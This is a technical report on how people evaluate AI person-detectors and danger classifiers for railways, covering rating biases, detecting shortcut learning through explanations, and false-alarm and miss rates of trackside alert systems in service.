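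The instructions may have encouraged participants to consider danger in their ratings. The video introduced the study as research into how people evaluate the safety of AI systems, and added that the system might not have attended to all relevant areas. The rating question then referred to the system's "job" without repeating what it was. Participants could reasonably have thought that a missed person on the track deserved a lower score. A narrower question, such as what share of the people present the system had marked, would probably have reduced the influence of danger. Still, the video stated the task and its limits clearly, and this did not stop danger from influencing the ratings.

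The participants also judged danger much more simply than train drivers do. They relied almost entirely on position, while drivers also consider what people are doing and whether they have noticed the train. Fewer than one explanation in 100 mentioned what somebody might do next. If the detector had missed the child on the gravel, the participants would presumably have deducted relatively little.

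Their emphasis on nearby people also doesn't suit a fast line. At the braking rate assumed earlier, a train can stop within 40 metres only if it is travelling at about 27 km/h or less. Trains might go that slowly in the yard where most of the images were taken. But a train at 120 km/h covers the last 40 metres in just over a second, too late for a flag to help. The miss that matters happens several hundred metres earlier, yet in the experiments, misses of people on the track were scored most mildly when the person was far away.

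### Whether danger belongs in the score

A person detector usually passes its results to another component, which works out whether anyone is in danger. If evaluators include danger in the detector's score, an engineer cannot tell whether a low score means that the detector misses many people or only a few in dangerous places. Suppose two detectors each miss one person in 20. The first happens to miss people close by on the track, and the second misses people far away and outside the danger zone. By the averages above, the sequences with misses would score about 36 for the first detector and 82 for the second, although both have a recall of 95 per cent.

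The difference may come entirely from where the actors stood in the test. The second detector could be just as likely to miss someone on the track, and a person it misses beside the track can step onto the track a few seconds later. The component that judges danger cannot correct a miss, because it never receives the person's position.

On the other hand, the detector is meant to prevent deaths, and some errors are far more dangerous than others, such as mistaking a person for smoke in the French safety authority's example. An evaluator who ignored consequences altogether might approve a detector with excellent recall whose few misses were all people lying on the track. The participants in Müller's experiments would probably have objected to such a detector.

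Müller also questions whether people can separate the two judgements. Human vision does not find a person and assess the danger in independent steps. Müller suggests that developers might aim for this connection in future systems, instead of seeing it only as a fault in human evaluators.

An evaluation should take into account how much danger a missed person was in, using a rule that the railway defines in advance. The safe.trAIn project did this by judging hits and misses against the definition of the safety function. A specification could similarly set a separate limit on the miss rate for people in the danger zone, or weight misses by the harm they cause. An assessor can examine and challenge such a rule, but can't do the same for weights that each evaluator applies privately.

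Those private weights seem to differ a great deal. For hard-to-see people close by in the danger zone, the standard deviation of participants' scores was 27.9 points, compared with 13.1 for people far away and outside it. The evaluators therefore disagreed most about the most dangerous misses. The number needed to estimate the average score to within 10 points, with 95 per cent confidence, is:

(1.96 × 27.9 ÷ 10)² ≈ 30 evaluators

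The same calculation gives about seven for the people far away and outside the danger zone. Some of the spread arises because each participant saw only a few sequences of each kind, so a larger set of scenes would reduce it. But two assessment teams of three or four people each could easily reach different results.

### How the method of asking changes the result

When the detector missed someone, participants scored the whole sequence lower than the average of its ten images. In the first experiment, hard-to-see misses averaged 74.5 when Müller took the mean of the image scores, but 66.2 when participants judged the sequence as a whole. For obvious misses, the figures were 69.0 and 53.9. With a pass mark of 70, the hard-to-see misses would have passed on the image average and failed on the sequence score, although the same participants judged the same images. For perfect output, the method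 made no difference.

A few bad images evidently weigh heavily in an overall impression. Müller notes that this may be too harsh, because a train would decide whether to brake from several images, and a momentary lapse need not matter. Scoring each image also shows more precisely where a detector struggles. It takes much more work, though: each participant gave 480 image scores but only 48 sequence scores. The cheaper method was at least not more lenient. (Participants always scored the images first, so the order may have contributed to the difference.)

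Evaluators also did not appear to reserve their lowest overall scores for complete failures. Sequences with a miss in two of the ten images averaged 69 points, those with a miss in three averaged 56, and those with a miss in all ten averaged 58. Under the one per cent target, never detecting a person is a failed encounter, while losing them for three images may still leave time to brake. These averages are only a rough comparison because the scenes also differed.

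Averaging the image scores does not solve this problem, because an average does not reflect whether the misses come early, when they matter most, or late. Many participants mentioned timing in their explanations, for example that the system had found someone too late, but a single number between 0 and 100 does not preserve that information.

Participants also gave no extra credit for difficult detections, although some praised the system in writing for marking people they could not yet see themselves. Perfect output scored about 95 whether the system had found one person or a large group, and whether the people were easy or hard to see. A common strategy was to start at the top of the scale and deduct points for errors.

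Finding a tiny figure far ahead is the most valuable thing a detector on a fast train can do, but a scale that only deducts points gives no extra credit for it. If two developers test their detectors on different scenes, a perfect result on easy scenes would score as well as a perfect result on hard ones. Müller suggests putting zero in the middle of the scale, so that evaluators can add points as well as deduct them, or using separate scales for good and bad performance.

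### What the experiments leave open

Some of the factors Müller wanted to compare varied together in the images. For instance, hard-to-see misses averaged 76 points in groups of five to seven people, but only 59 in groups of eight or more. The larger groups were often in danger, for example because they were crossing the tracks, so the number of people may have had little to do with the difference. With only 48 sequences, Müller could not balance every factor.

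Visibility was also confounded with timing. People tended to be tiny at the start of a sequence and larger later, so a hard-to-see miss often looked like a late detection, whereas an obvious miss looked as if the system had lost someone it had already found. Participants may have disliked this inconsistency as much as the miss itself.

The simulated output was also simpler than a real detector's. Each person was either marked or unmarked, with no indication of how confident the system was. Because Müller chose the errors, the experiments provide evidence only about evaluators, not about how often any detector misses people. Unlike real assessors, the evaluators had no test reports to read and no colleagues to argue with.

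The most important limitation is that none of the participants took part as an expert. Müller expects AI specialists to pay more attention than lay people to what a detector can do, and railway specialists to focus even more on danger than the lay participants did. If so, two members of the same assessment team could score the same output very differently. Müller also warns that training often fails to remove biases.

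Later XRAISE work has not settled this. Müller and Klausing again recruited their 59 participants from the university's pool. Romy Müller's staff page at TU Dresden gives 2025 as the project's final year and lists publications up to 2026, but it lists no study in which railway or AI experts evaluate a detector. Müller and Schmidt interviewed train drivers, but the drivers judged situations on the track rather than a system's output.

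### Rules for a better audit

If the images have reliable labels, software can determine who was present and whom the detector marked, so an audit should not ask people to rate this. People still have to judge whether the scenes are representative of the railway line, whether several misses have a common cause, and whether the result is acceptable. The danger in a scene and the order of presentation could also influence those judgements.

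The record of an encounter needs separate entries for the detector's task performance and the consequences, so that readers can see both. The following record describes an invented encounter in which a train travelling at 120 km/h approaches someone in a dark coat lying between the rails.

| What to record | How to establish it | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | A program compares the output with the labels | Marked in 4 of 10 images |
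| Timing | Distance at which the detector first marks the person and keeps doing so | 310 metres |
| Difficulty | People who have not seen the output look for the person in the images | Visible from 400 metres |
| Consequence | Calculation from speed, distance and braking rate | Train reaches the person at about 94 km/h |

The detector detected the person 90 metres later than human viewers did, so its developers have something to improve. But even a detector as good as those viewers would have been too late, so the railway also needs a better camera or a lower speed. An engineer who saw only the low score of 36 might spend months retraining the detector without addressing the camera or the speed.

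If an audit uses ratings, the assessor should fix the wording of the rating question, the unit to be rated (an image or a whole encounter) and the pass mark before anyone sees the results. Otherwise a developer could choose the method that produces the higher score. The question should name the task, and misses and false alarms should have separate scales. Evaluators should include railway and AI specialists, who should score independently before discussing their answers. The audit report should give the spread of their scores as well as the average.

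An assessor can also test the evaluators with pairs of sequences. A pair might show the same actor, equally visible and missed by the detector in the same images, once between the rails and once well away from them. The task performance scores should be the same, but the consequence scores should differ. If an evaluator gives 40 and 80 for task performance, danger has shifted that score by 40 points. Mixing a few such pairs in with the real material would show whether the separate scales work, and would be a simple way to run the missing experiment with experts.

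## Whether explanations help people notice a flawed classifier

An audit that checks only a classifier's outputs can approve one that gives right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, if every dangerous scene in the training images shows the same brick shed, the classifier can learn to flag the shed. This is called shortcut learning, which means relying on something that accompanied the right answer in the training data instead of on what makes the answer right. If the test images come from the same site, the classifier may pass and then miss a child near the tracks somewhere else. In a related problem, overfitting, the classifier uses such details in addition to the relevant features, for instance because its developers trained it for too long.

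Explanations are meant to expose these flaws before a classifier goes into service. In safe.trAIn, saliency maps (heatmaps) and TCAV tests only partly exposed them. Another kind of explanation shows people images that the classifier treats alike, and they have to work out what the images have in common. Two experiments from the XRAISE project tested whether people can do that.

### How an explanation by similar images works

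Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, describe a method that has three steps.

1. A program starts from the classifier's score for its answer and works backwards through the network. It divides each unit's share of the score, its relevance, among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed.
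2. It ranks the units in one layer by relevance and picks the highest.
3. It searches a collection of images for those in which the same unit was most relevant to the answer, and shows the part of each image that mattered.

The rule for dividing the score is:

relevance passed from unit j back to unit i = (contribution of i to j ÷ total input to j) × relevance of j

If the score for "dangerous" is 10 and three units contributed 6, 3 and 1 to it, those contributions are the units' relevances. A unit in the layer below that supplied half the input to the unit with relevance 6 receives 3 from it, and so on down to the pixels.

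Achtibat and colleagues choose images by relevance because a unit can respond strongly to an image without supporting the network's answer. In one network, several units responded to buttons of any kind. The units for round buttons also responded to laptop keys, but their response counted as evidence against "laptop".

The method uncovered a real shortcut in a widely used image classifier. For a picture of a safe, the heatmap highlighted a band across the middle, but this explained little. The similar images showed that the units behind it responded to thin white lettering, and the band contained a watermark. Pictures of whistles, mops and can openers carried similar watermarks, and the classifier used those too. When the researchers switched off the watermark units, the classifier still recognised the safe, so the shortcut helped but was not decisive. One of these units also helped to recognise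 a puma's whiskers, so deleting it could have made the classifier less accurate.

### Reading a feature off what stays the same

Suppose a classifier flags a child on the gravel, and the explanation consists of five other images. Features the classifier uses should be the same in all five images, while those it ignores should vary.

| Feature | In the five similar images | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
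| Distance from the rails | Always under a metre | The classifier uses distance |
| Action | Walking, sitting, kneeling | It does not depend on one action |
| Clothing | All different | It ignores clothing |
| Background | Always the same brick shed | It may have learned a shortcut |

The shed is a stronger warning if it is rare in the collection. If the classifier ignored the background and the five images were independent, the chance that all five would show the shed would be the proportion of images containing it, raised to the fifth power. That is about 0.001 per cent if a tenth of the images show the shed, but 59 per cent if nine tenths do. In a collection from a single site, such as the Görlitz recordings, a constant background is therefore weak evidence that the classifier relies on it. The search should also take no more than one image from each video sequence.

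A constant background is not always a fault. Train drivers have good reason to judge a person on a platform differently from a person on open track. Someone who knows railways has to decide which parts of the surroundings should be allowed to affect the classifier's answer.

### People noticed errors about the tracks

In *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, Müller showed 33 people 60 scenes that an AI had supposedly classified as dangerous or not. There was no real AI, and Müller chose the scenes, decisions and explanations by hand. Each explanation consisted of five snippets from other railway images. Participants first said whether they agreed with the decision, then rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. The examples below are for a scene in which someone walks on the tracks, but the ratings are averages over all scenes.

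| Kind of explanation | What the five snippets show | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | People walking on tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalising over actions | People doing various things on tracks | 54.8 |
| Systematically wrong action | People standing on tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation to the tracks | People walking, on the tracks or elsewhere | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | People in blue jeans | 31.9 |

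Participants clearly noticed when the explanation got the relation to the tracks wrong. They rated generalisations lower than precise matches and no differently from wrong actions, although Müller had expected them to rate generalisations as highly as precise matches and above systematic errors. When they commented on how closely the snippets matched the scene, they often wanted a closer match and never complained that the match was too close.

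In this example they had a point, because someone standing on the tracks is in as much danger as someone walking there. But the difference between the two explanations matters to an assessor. Snippets of people walking, sitting and lying on the rails would be reassuring, because they suggest that the classifier responds to anyone on the track. If every snippet showed someone standing, the assessor should ask whether the classifier would miss a person who has collapsed.

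The ratings also depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the decision. Even irrelevant explanations averaged between 44 and 51 points when participants agreed, while precise explanations averaged between 33 and 41 when they disagreed. Rating a right answer with a bad reason above a wrong answer with a good one may be fair for a single decision, but a classifier that relies on a shortcut gives right answers throughout its test, so ratings of this kind would tend to favour it.

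Even the low score for irrelevant explanations is weaker evidence than it seems that people notice a flawed classifier. When participants were asked to name what the snippets showed, only 42 per cent of their labels for these explanations mentioned a surface feature such as clothing. Some participants just wrote "person". The snippets also showed no relation to the tracks, and participants usually objected when tracks were missing, so the missing tracks may have lowered the score more than the focus on jeans did. A real classifier that relied on orange jackets would probably produce snippets of workers beside the rails, which would look much more sensible.

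### A constant background did not bother them

Müller and Klausing then tested the effect of the background directly. Each of the 59 participants rated 128 explanations of a simulated danger classifier. Each explanation showed five images similar to the classified scene. For each of four features, either all five images matched the scene or only two or three did.

| Feature | Rating when it stayed the same | Rating when it varied | Difference |
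|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

The preference for sameness was strongest for distance, which matters most for danger. For the background, the difference was small and could easily be due to chance. Opposing preferences could have cancelled out in the average, so Müller and Klausing also looked at individual ratings. Forty of the 59 participants rated constant and varied backgrounds within five points of each other, 14 preferred constant ones, and only five (8.5 per cent) preferred varied ones.

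This happened even though an introductory video had used the example of recognising a dog to warn that images can be too similar, and that a classifier with such explanations may fail on new pictures. The backgrounds all came from one railway test site and differed only superficially, so nobody had a good reason to want them constant.

When the distance varied, participants gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. Shortcut learning would produce this pattern, because the classifier appears to respond to the background and ignore where the person is. Müller and Klausing suggest that participants wanted at least something to match. Participants may instead have read the images as they would a human explanation, in which a speaker keeps unimportant details constant to draw attention to a difference.

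The experiment does not prove that people cannot spot the problem. Müller and Klausing asked how well the AI had done its job, not which features it had used or whether it would work at another site. Someone could notice the repeated background, consider it unimportant for danger and leave it out of the rating. Müller and Klausing think people are likely to do this, rating how relevant a feature is instead of how the classifier uses it. A more specific question might produce better answers.

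Real explanations would probably be harder to interpret. The same shed is easy to notice when it appears five times, but a classifier might instead rely on sunshine or open countryside, and then no two backgrounds would look alike.

### Why simpler flaws were easier to find

Müller and Klausing cite earlier studies in which explanations helped people detect biases, but those studies used easier tasks, and not all of them used similar images.

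Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which relied on a thick black border around its images. They told participants about the border and asked whether it had affected each of the classifier's answers. When the explanation consisted of similar images, participants recognised the border's influence in 89.1 per cent of cases and correctly ruled it out in 72.6 per cent. With the best of four heatmap methods, the figures were 74.9 and 52.6 per cent. Each method had only 25 participants, but the differences are large.

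Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The most confident participants used a heatmap method and did little better than guessing. Those who saw similar images as explanations performed best but found them the least clear.

Suppose one in ten classifiers submitted for approval has a shortcut, and assessors perform as well as the participants in the border study did. Of 100 classifiers, they would catch about nine of the ten flawed ones and wrongly suspect about 25 of the 90 sound ones, so only about a quarter of their suspicions would be correct.

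People are much better at noticing a flawed classifier when they know what to look for. In Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues' *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), 200 people used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. Some of the classifiers relied on an artefact added to the training images, and the researchers told only one group of participants about possible artefacts. The table gives the median ratings for the flawed classifiers, so lower is better.

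| Explanation | Participants not told of artefacts | Participants told of artefacts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

Explanations made the uninformed participants a little more cautious, but only the informed group with concept tests rejected the flawed classifiers. In technical measurements, even the concept test had difficulty with a blurred background, which is less conspicuous than a text tag or stripes.

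*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown artefacts. But it proposes a way of scoring explanation methods, and people may not notice a difference that a program can measure.

Heatmaps can be enough to reveal a flaw when the classifier relies on a separate part of the image, such as the background. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with 1,150 people. In one, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the snow or grass behind them. Participants studied some of its answers and then predicted its answers to new pictures. After three rounds, those who had seen the best heatmaps were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for those who had seen none. But no heatmap method helped people predict when a classifier would confuse kit foxes with red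 foxes. The heatmaps highlighted similar-looking parts of both animals, and Colin and colleagues suspect that people knew where to look but not what to look for.

Danger near a railway is even harder to identify from example images, because much of it depends on relations between things, such as the distance between a person and the rails. A watermark can be cut out and shown alone, but a picture of that distance must include both the person and the rails. It will also show clothing, weather and background, so the viewer has to compare these details across five images to find what repeats.

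In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) showed people artificial images of abstract animals made of blocks. The classifier sorted the animals mainly by the position of their legs relative to the spine, but also used the colour and shape of the blocks. Participants judged whether each of five features mattered to the classifier, so guessing would have been right half the time. Participants who saw groups of similar images with highlighted regions were right only 32 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent for those who saw no explanation, just pictures sorted by the classifier's score.

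The highlighted regions usually covered the whole animal, so participants could not tell whether its colour, shape or posture had mattered. Four out of five wrongly concluded that the background had mattered. This is the opposite of the mistake in Müller and Klausing's experiment, and an assessor could make either one. The result also suggests an easy precaution for railways, which is to sort the test scenes by danger score and look at them before looking at any explanation.

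### What might be different for professional assessors

Both railway experiments tested lay people, so we don't know how professional assessors would do. Knowledge of machine learning may help, since a specialist should know that a repeated background is a bad sign. But about half of Adebayo and colleagues' participants had trained a model, and the uninformed group still did not reject the flawed classifiers.

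Railway expertise could help or hinder people in noticing a flawed classifier. Train drivers attend more to people's actions, so they might object to a wrong action that Müller's participants tolerated. But they might also find a sensible reason for a constant background that is really a shortcut the classifier has learned.

Clear instructions seem to help with simpler tasks. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked six people to mark the features that a bird classifier should not use. For one type of model, they showed participants the ten image patches that best represented each feature. Many water birds in the training data appeared in front of water, so the classifier did worst on birds in unusual surroundings, with an accuracy of 71.9 per cent. Removing the marked features raised this to 74.4 per cent, and retraining the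 classifier to avoid them raised it to 79.4 per cent.

The experiment had only six reviewers, and their task was easy because a patch of bamboo on its own is obviously not part of a bird. It also tested the repaired classifier rather than counting the bad features each person found. It does show that finding a shortcut is not enough to fix the classifier. With another type of model, removing the marked features lowered the worst group's accuracy from 25.8 to 13.9 per cent, and after ordinary retraining the classifier learned new background features in place of the old ones.

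A test of trained assessors should use real danger classifiers, some with a deliberate shortcut and some without, without revealing which are which. The assessors should name the feature they suspect and predict a scene in which the classifier will fail. This would measure both missed shortcuts and false suspicions, which a rating from 0 to 100 cannot separate.

### Swapping the background

A tester can avoid some of these problems of interpretation by changing one feature of an image and checking whether the classifier's answer changes. The altered image is called a counterfactual. For the child on the gravel, the tester would replace the shed with a hedge and leave the child, the rails and the distance between them unchanged.

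Adebayo and colleagues used a similar test to confirm that their flawed classifiers really were flawed. They added the artefact to images without it and counted how many switched to the class associated with it. They treated a classifier as reliant on the artefact if more than 85 per cent switched, and as sound if fewer than 10 per cent did.

For a railway, the more dangerous change is a lost flag. In an invented example, a tester swaps the background in 200 correctly flagged scenes, and 18 lose their flag. Traces left by the editing may have caused some of these losses, so the tester also cuts out each person and pastes them back into the original scene. Four scenes lose their flag in this second test. That leaves about 14 scenes, or 7 per cent, that probably lost their flag because of the new background. The classifier would count as sound under Adebayo and colleagues' limit. But if a fifth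 of the people on the line appear in front of such backgrounds, the shortcut alone would cause misses in about 1.4 per cent of encounters, more than the whole 1 per cent target.

Software can also generate counterfactuals, but people may misread them. Sixt and colleagues showed some participants sequences in which a picture changed gradually until the classifier changed its answer. All of them recognised that the position of the legs mattered, compared with 86 per cent of those who saw only sorted pictures, an encouraging result for a relational feature. However, fewer recognised that the background was irrelevant (79 against 96 per cent), because the generated pictures also changed it slightly and some participants took this for a clue. A railway tester should therefore measure what else changed in the pictures before showing them to anyone.

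The altered images can then serve as training data. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a reviewer sees each original image beside its altered version and decides whether to add the altered one to the training set. A control with random choices tests whether the reviewer's judgement improves the classifier beyond the effect of the extra images. In most of the experiments, however, the reviewer was another network.

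### Searching for groups that the classifier misses

Counterfactuals require someone to suspect a feature first. Software can search the test results for groups of images with unusually many errors without anyone suspecting a feature. An example in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) uses about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The classifier's overall error rate was under 6 per cent, but the search found a group of 4,050 photographs, 92 per cent of which the classifier got wrong.

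That search method did not identify what the photographs had in common, so a person would again have to look at similar images and guess. The alternative is to search using features that people have named in advance, such as age. On a railway, these could be posture, clothing, distance and light. The results are easy to understand, but the search cannot find a weakness that depends on a feature missing from the list.

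Software might also help people identify recurring features. In *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) extract the sounds that drove a classifier's decisions, use audio-language models to describe them, and use a language model to list the recurring concepts. People then check the list for shortcuts. An image version could report that all five similar scenes were sunny and compare this with the share of sunny scenes in the whole collection. People would still have to decide whether the sunshine matters, but they wouldn't have to notice it unaided.

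Any search through many groups will also find some where the detector looks weak only by chance. If a detector misses 1 per cent of people everywhere and the software checks 200 separate groups of 20 people, about three groups will contain two or more misses, an observed miss rate of at least 10 per cent. The tester needs fresh images of each suspicious group to tell a real error mode from chance. For people lying on the track at dusk, that probably means staging the scene again.

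## Alarm systems in service where a person checks each alert

A railway can use a detector before anyone has shown how rarely it misses people, as long as the detector only sends alerts and staff decide how to respond. China does something like this. In August 2026 Liu Yan, an official at China's railway regulator, told reporters that about 56,000 cameras along high-speed lines feed a system that combines video and radar to recognise people and objects on the track. According to the news site 上游新闻, the cameras cover places such as tunnel mouths and bridge ends, and the railway had handled nearly 310,000 valid alarms by April 2026.

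Liu's remarks, as published in that account and in a second account of the same press conference, *人工智能+铁路应用场景，国家铁路局有新动作* (安, 2026), include no figures for misses or false alarms. No such figures appear to be public for the network as a whole.

The closest evidence is in *Human intrusion detection for high-speed railway perimeter under all-weather condition*, in which Guo, Shi and colleagues at the China Academy of Railway Sciences tested a camera and radar system with a range of 200 metres. They staged 475 intrusions, many under artificial rain or fog. The system missed fewer than 20 per cent in rain and fewer than 15 per cent in fog. In clear weather it missed people only when equipment or vehicles hid them. In another 166 trials designed to provoke false alarms, the system raised 30, mostly because of moving plants. All the intruders crossed the track or walked along the fence, so the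 tests did not measure how well the system detects someone lying still.

Individual sensors can do much worse in bad weather. In *高速铁路周界入侵监测设备性能测试方法*, another team at the academy, 暴, 时 and colleagues (2024), found that radar missed more than half of staged intrusions in heavy rain and lidar missed 98 per cent in very dense fog.

Guo and colleagues also monitored a working line for a month. They report 259 correct alarms, no false ones and no misses, but don't describe how they looked for misses. Patrols and maintenance work set off all the alarms. In the US Federal Railroad Administration's *Development of Railroad Trespassing Database Using Artificial Intelligence*, researchers from Rutgers University counted alarms for authorised people as false. By that definition, the Chinese system's precision, the share of its flags that are real cases, would have been zero instead of 100 per cent.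 If the regulator counts as Guo and colleagues do, many of the 310,000 valid alarms may have been for railway staff at work.

### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose that software judges the picture from one trackside camera once a minute, which makes 525,600 decisions a year. Ten of them coincide with a real intrusion, and the software flags all ten. It also raises a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of the others:

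false alerts = 525,590 × 0.001 ≈ 526

share of alerts that are real = 10 ÷ (10 + 526) ≈ 1.9 per cent

The software is correct in 99.9 per cent of its decisions and misses nobody, yet about 98 per cent of its alerts are false because intrusions are so rare.

| False alarms per decision | False alerts a year | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 526 | 2% |
| 0.01% | 53 | 16% |
| 0.001% | 5 | 66% |

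At the 0.1 per cent rate, the person checking this camera gets about ten false alerts a week and a real one every five weeks. One hundred such cameras would produce an alert every ten minutes, day and night. Because 98 per cent of the alerts are false, staff learn to dismiss them at a glance. On China's 56,000 cameras, the same rate would produce 29 million false alerts a year, so the system there must either have a far lower rate or filter its alerts before anyone sees them.

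Precision is much higher where real events are common. Seibu Railway in Tokyo tested stereo cameras for detecting people left on a level crossing after the barriers come down. 西武鉄道's *3D 画像解析踏切監視システム導入実証* records 3,332 alarms in 774 days at one crossing, of which 94, or 2.8 per cent, were false. But many of the correct alarms lasted only a moment, as people ducked under or pushed past a barrier that had just closed.

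At a busy crossing in New Jersey, the Rutgers team's software reported 29,252 trespass events, about 31 per cent of them false. The false alarm rate later fell to as low as 8 per cent. Around four fifths of the false alarms occurred because the software wrongly detected that the crossing's warning lights were on, for example when headlights shone on them, so better person detection would not have prevented those alarms.

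Staff can also make mistakes when sorting alerts. Guidance from the Federal Railroad Administration warns that if the video lags behind the sensor, staff may record a real trespass as a false alarm. This error lowers the detector's measured precision and hides a failure in the response.

### What staff did with the alerts at Willesden Green

From October 2022 to September 2023, Transport for London (TfL) ran software on the existing cameras at Willesden Green Underground station to detect people on the track, as well as wheelchairs, litter, fare evasion and much else. *Smart Stations*, an internal TfL review, reports more than 44,000 alerts, including some from staged tests. The system acknowledged 25,000 of these automatically and sent more than 19,000, or about 55 a day, to station supervisors.

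| Alert | Problem | TfL's response |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycles and e-scooters | Software confused e-scooters with children's scooters | Switched off |
| Litter | Usually correct, but so frequent that it annoyed staff | Switched off |
| Someone passing a platform-end gate | Often the driver of a train that had terminated there | Removed one gate |
| Fare evasion | Parents going through the gates with children | Excluded people below gate height |

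Direct sunlight and shadows caused further errors. Supervisors still marked only 1 per cent of alerts as invalid, but that figure leaves out correct alerts that needed no action, which had a separate label. It also leaves out any errors among the alerts that staff ignored, because nobody judged them.

Supervisors acknowledged over 60 per cent of the alerts they received, but only 36 per cent of the about 4,500 in the safeguarding group, which included people leaning over the platform edge or standing beyond the yellow line. Nearly 2,000 of the safeguarding alerts were for someone sitting on a bench for more than ten minutes, which may help explain the low figure. Use of the system was voluntary and declined in the later months. Some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or days late, so TfL set the system to acknowledge them automatically after an hour, which lowered the recorded average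 response time but did not make anyone respond sooner.

Staff may have seen alerts they didn't acknowledge, since alerts also popped up on a tablet in the office. More than 300 alerts led to an extra announcement telling passengers to stand back, and supervisors sent staff to help after alerts about people on the track. Night supervisors asked TfL to turn off every alert except "person on track" while the station was closed. It would make sense to keep that alert separate during the day as well, so that alerts about litter and benches don't distract staff from it.

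The system also failed without anyone noticing at once. One of its two graphics processors stopped working, and the team found out only because planned test events produced no alerts. Another time, the system was offline for several days because a SIM card had reached its data limit. A supervisor who receives no alerts cannot tell whether the track is empty or the detector is off. Four days offline in a year is 1.1 per cent of the time, which alone would exceed safe.trAIn's 1 per cent target.

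### When alerts add protection and when they replace it

An alert protects someone only if the detector flags the person and a member of staff responds in time. As a hypothetical example, if the detector flags 95 per cent of people in danger and staff respond in time to 60 per cent of those alerts, the system protects 57 per cent of them. Assessors would not accept that rate for a driverless train, but it can still be a real improvement at a station where people are already watching.

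Suppose that staff and drivers notice 70 per cent of people in time without any alerts. If they keep watching as carefully as before, and the alerts work equally well for the people they overlook, the total rises to 87 per cent:

1 − 0.30 × 0.43 ≈ 0.87

If staff come to rely on the alerts and notice only 30 per cent of people themselves, the total detected falls back to 70 per cent, the same as without the system. If they stop watching altogether, it drops to 57 per cent, and people near the track are less safe than before.

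The safety claim for an alert system is therefore mainly about staff. The railway has to show that staff keep watching, but not that the detector rarely misses anyone. Reducing false alarms makes this harder in one respect, because staff have more reason to rely on a detector whose alerts are usually right.

A detector that is known to miss some people can still be acceptable. The US Federal Transit Administration (2021) evaluated a system in Los Angeles that detects people entering the track from a platform, and judged it ready to use "after adjusting expectations related to false negatives". That is reasonable if the alerts add to existing monitoring of the platforms, but not if a transit company plans to reduce that monitoring.

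The Tokyo railway Odakyu uses software to detect people falling from the platforms at two stations, Kyodo and Soshigaya-Okura (小田急電鉄, 2024). According to the supplier's account, Panasonic Connect's *画像解析とディープラーニング技術の活用でホームから線路への転落を自動検知*, the system dates from April 2020, and Odakyu wanted an alternative to platform doors, which would have required reinforcing the platforms. The software adds protection to an open platform by helping staff stop the train sooner after a fall, but it can't prevent the fall as a door can.

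In October 2024 Odakyu began a three-month trial with 20 cameras at two more stations, and the events to detect again included falls from the platform. According to 小田急電鉄's *10 月 10 日、駅構内カメラ映像への行動認識AI の活用に関する実証スタート* (2024), the railway wants to be able to operate safely in 2035 with 30 per cent fewer operating staff than in 2020. Alerts would then replace some of the watching people do now, so the miss rate would matter much more. Odakyu's announcements contain no miss or false alarm rates.

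Odakyu has removed the human check at level crossings. 小田急電鉄's *６月２４日、小田急線で「AI 踏切画像解析システム」を導入* (2026) describes software that has run at four crossings since June 2026. When the software detects a pedestrian or cyclist inside the closed barriers, its signal makes approaching trains brake and lights a warning for their drivers. Nobody can ignore the alarm or respond late, but a false alarm stops a train. The crossings keep their emergency buttons, so the software still mostly adds to existing protection. Seibu similarly linked its cameras to warning lights for drivers, and deliberately did not class them as safety equipment, to avoid excessive cost.

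New York's transit agency, the MTA, plans to spend $5 million to $10 million to test cameras at the front of a subway train. Khalifeh (2026) reports in *MTA wants AI cameras on subway trains to spot people on the tracks* that the cameras would alert the train operator, who would presumably keep watching the track. There are no results yet. In Route Fifty's *New York MTA seeks AI subway ‘track intrusion’ tech* (2026), Celeste Kirkland, a union safety director, asks how the agency will handle false positives in a subway with smoke, poor lighting and crowded platforms.

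Trains on London's Docklands Light Railway run without a driver at the front, so alerts there supplement less human monitoring. In the railway's trial at Custom House station, the alerts go to a control centre, according to ActonW3's *TfL Plans Use of AI to Identify Risks on Platforms*.

### Measuring misses in service

A count of valid alarms cannot show how many people a system missed. China's regulator would have announced the same 310,000 valid alarms whether the system had missed nothing (100 per cent recall) or another 310,000 people and objects (50 per cent recall). A rising count is also ambiguous, because the software may just be missing fewer people than before. At Willesden Green, the team watched hours of recordings to find fare evaders the software had missed, then used those examples to retrain it. Alerts rose sharply, which suggests that the earlier count had left out many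 people.

Watching all the video is the most direct way to find misses. The Rutgers team did this for three separate days at the New Jersey crossing and found no misses. Pedestrians trespassed there about 18 times a day, so three typical days would contain about 54 cases. With no misses in 54 cases, the test-size formula used for the 1 per cent target can only put the miss rate for pedestrians below about 5.4 per cent. On a line with ten intrusions a year, three days of video would have a 92 per cent chance of containing no intrusions.

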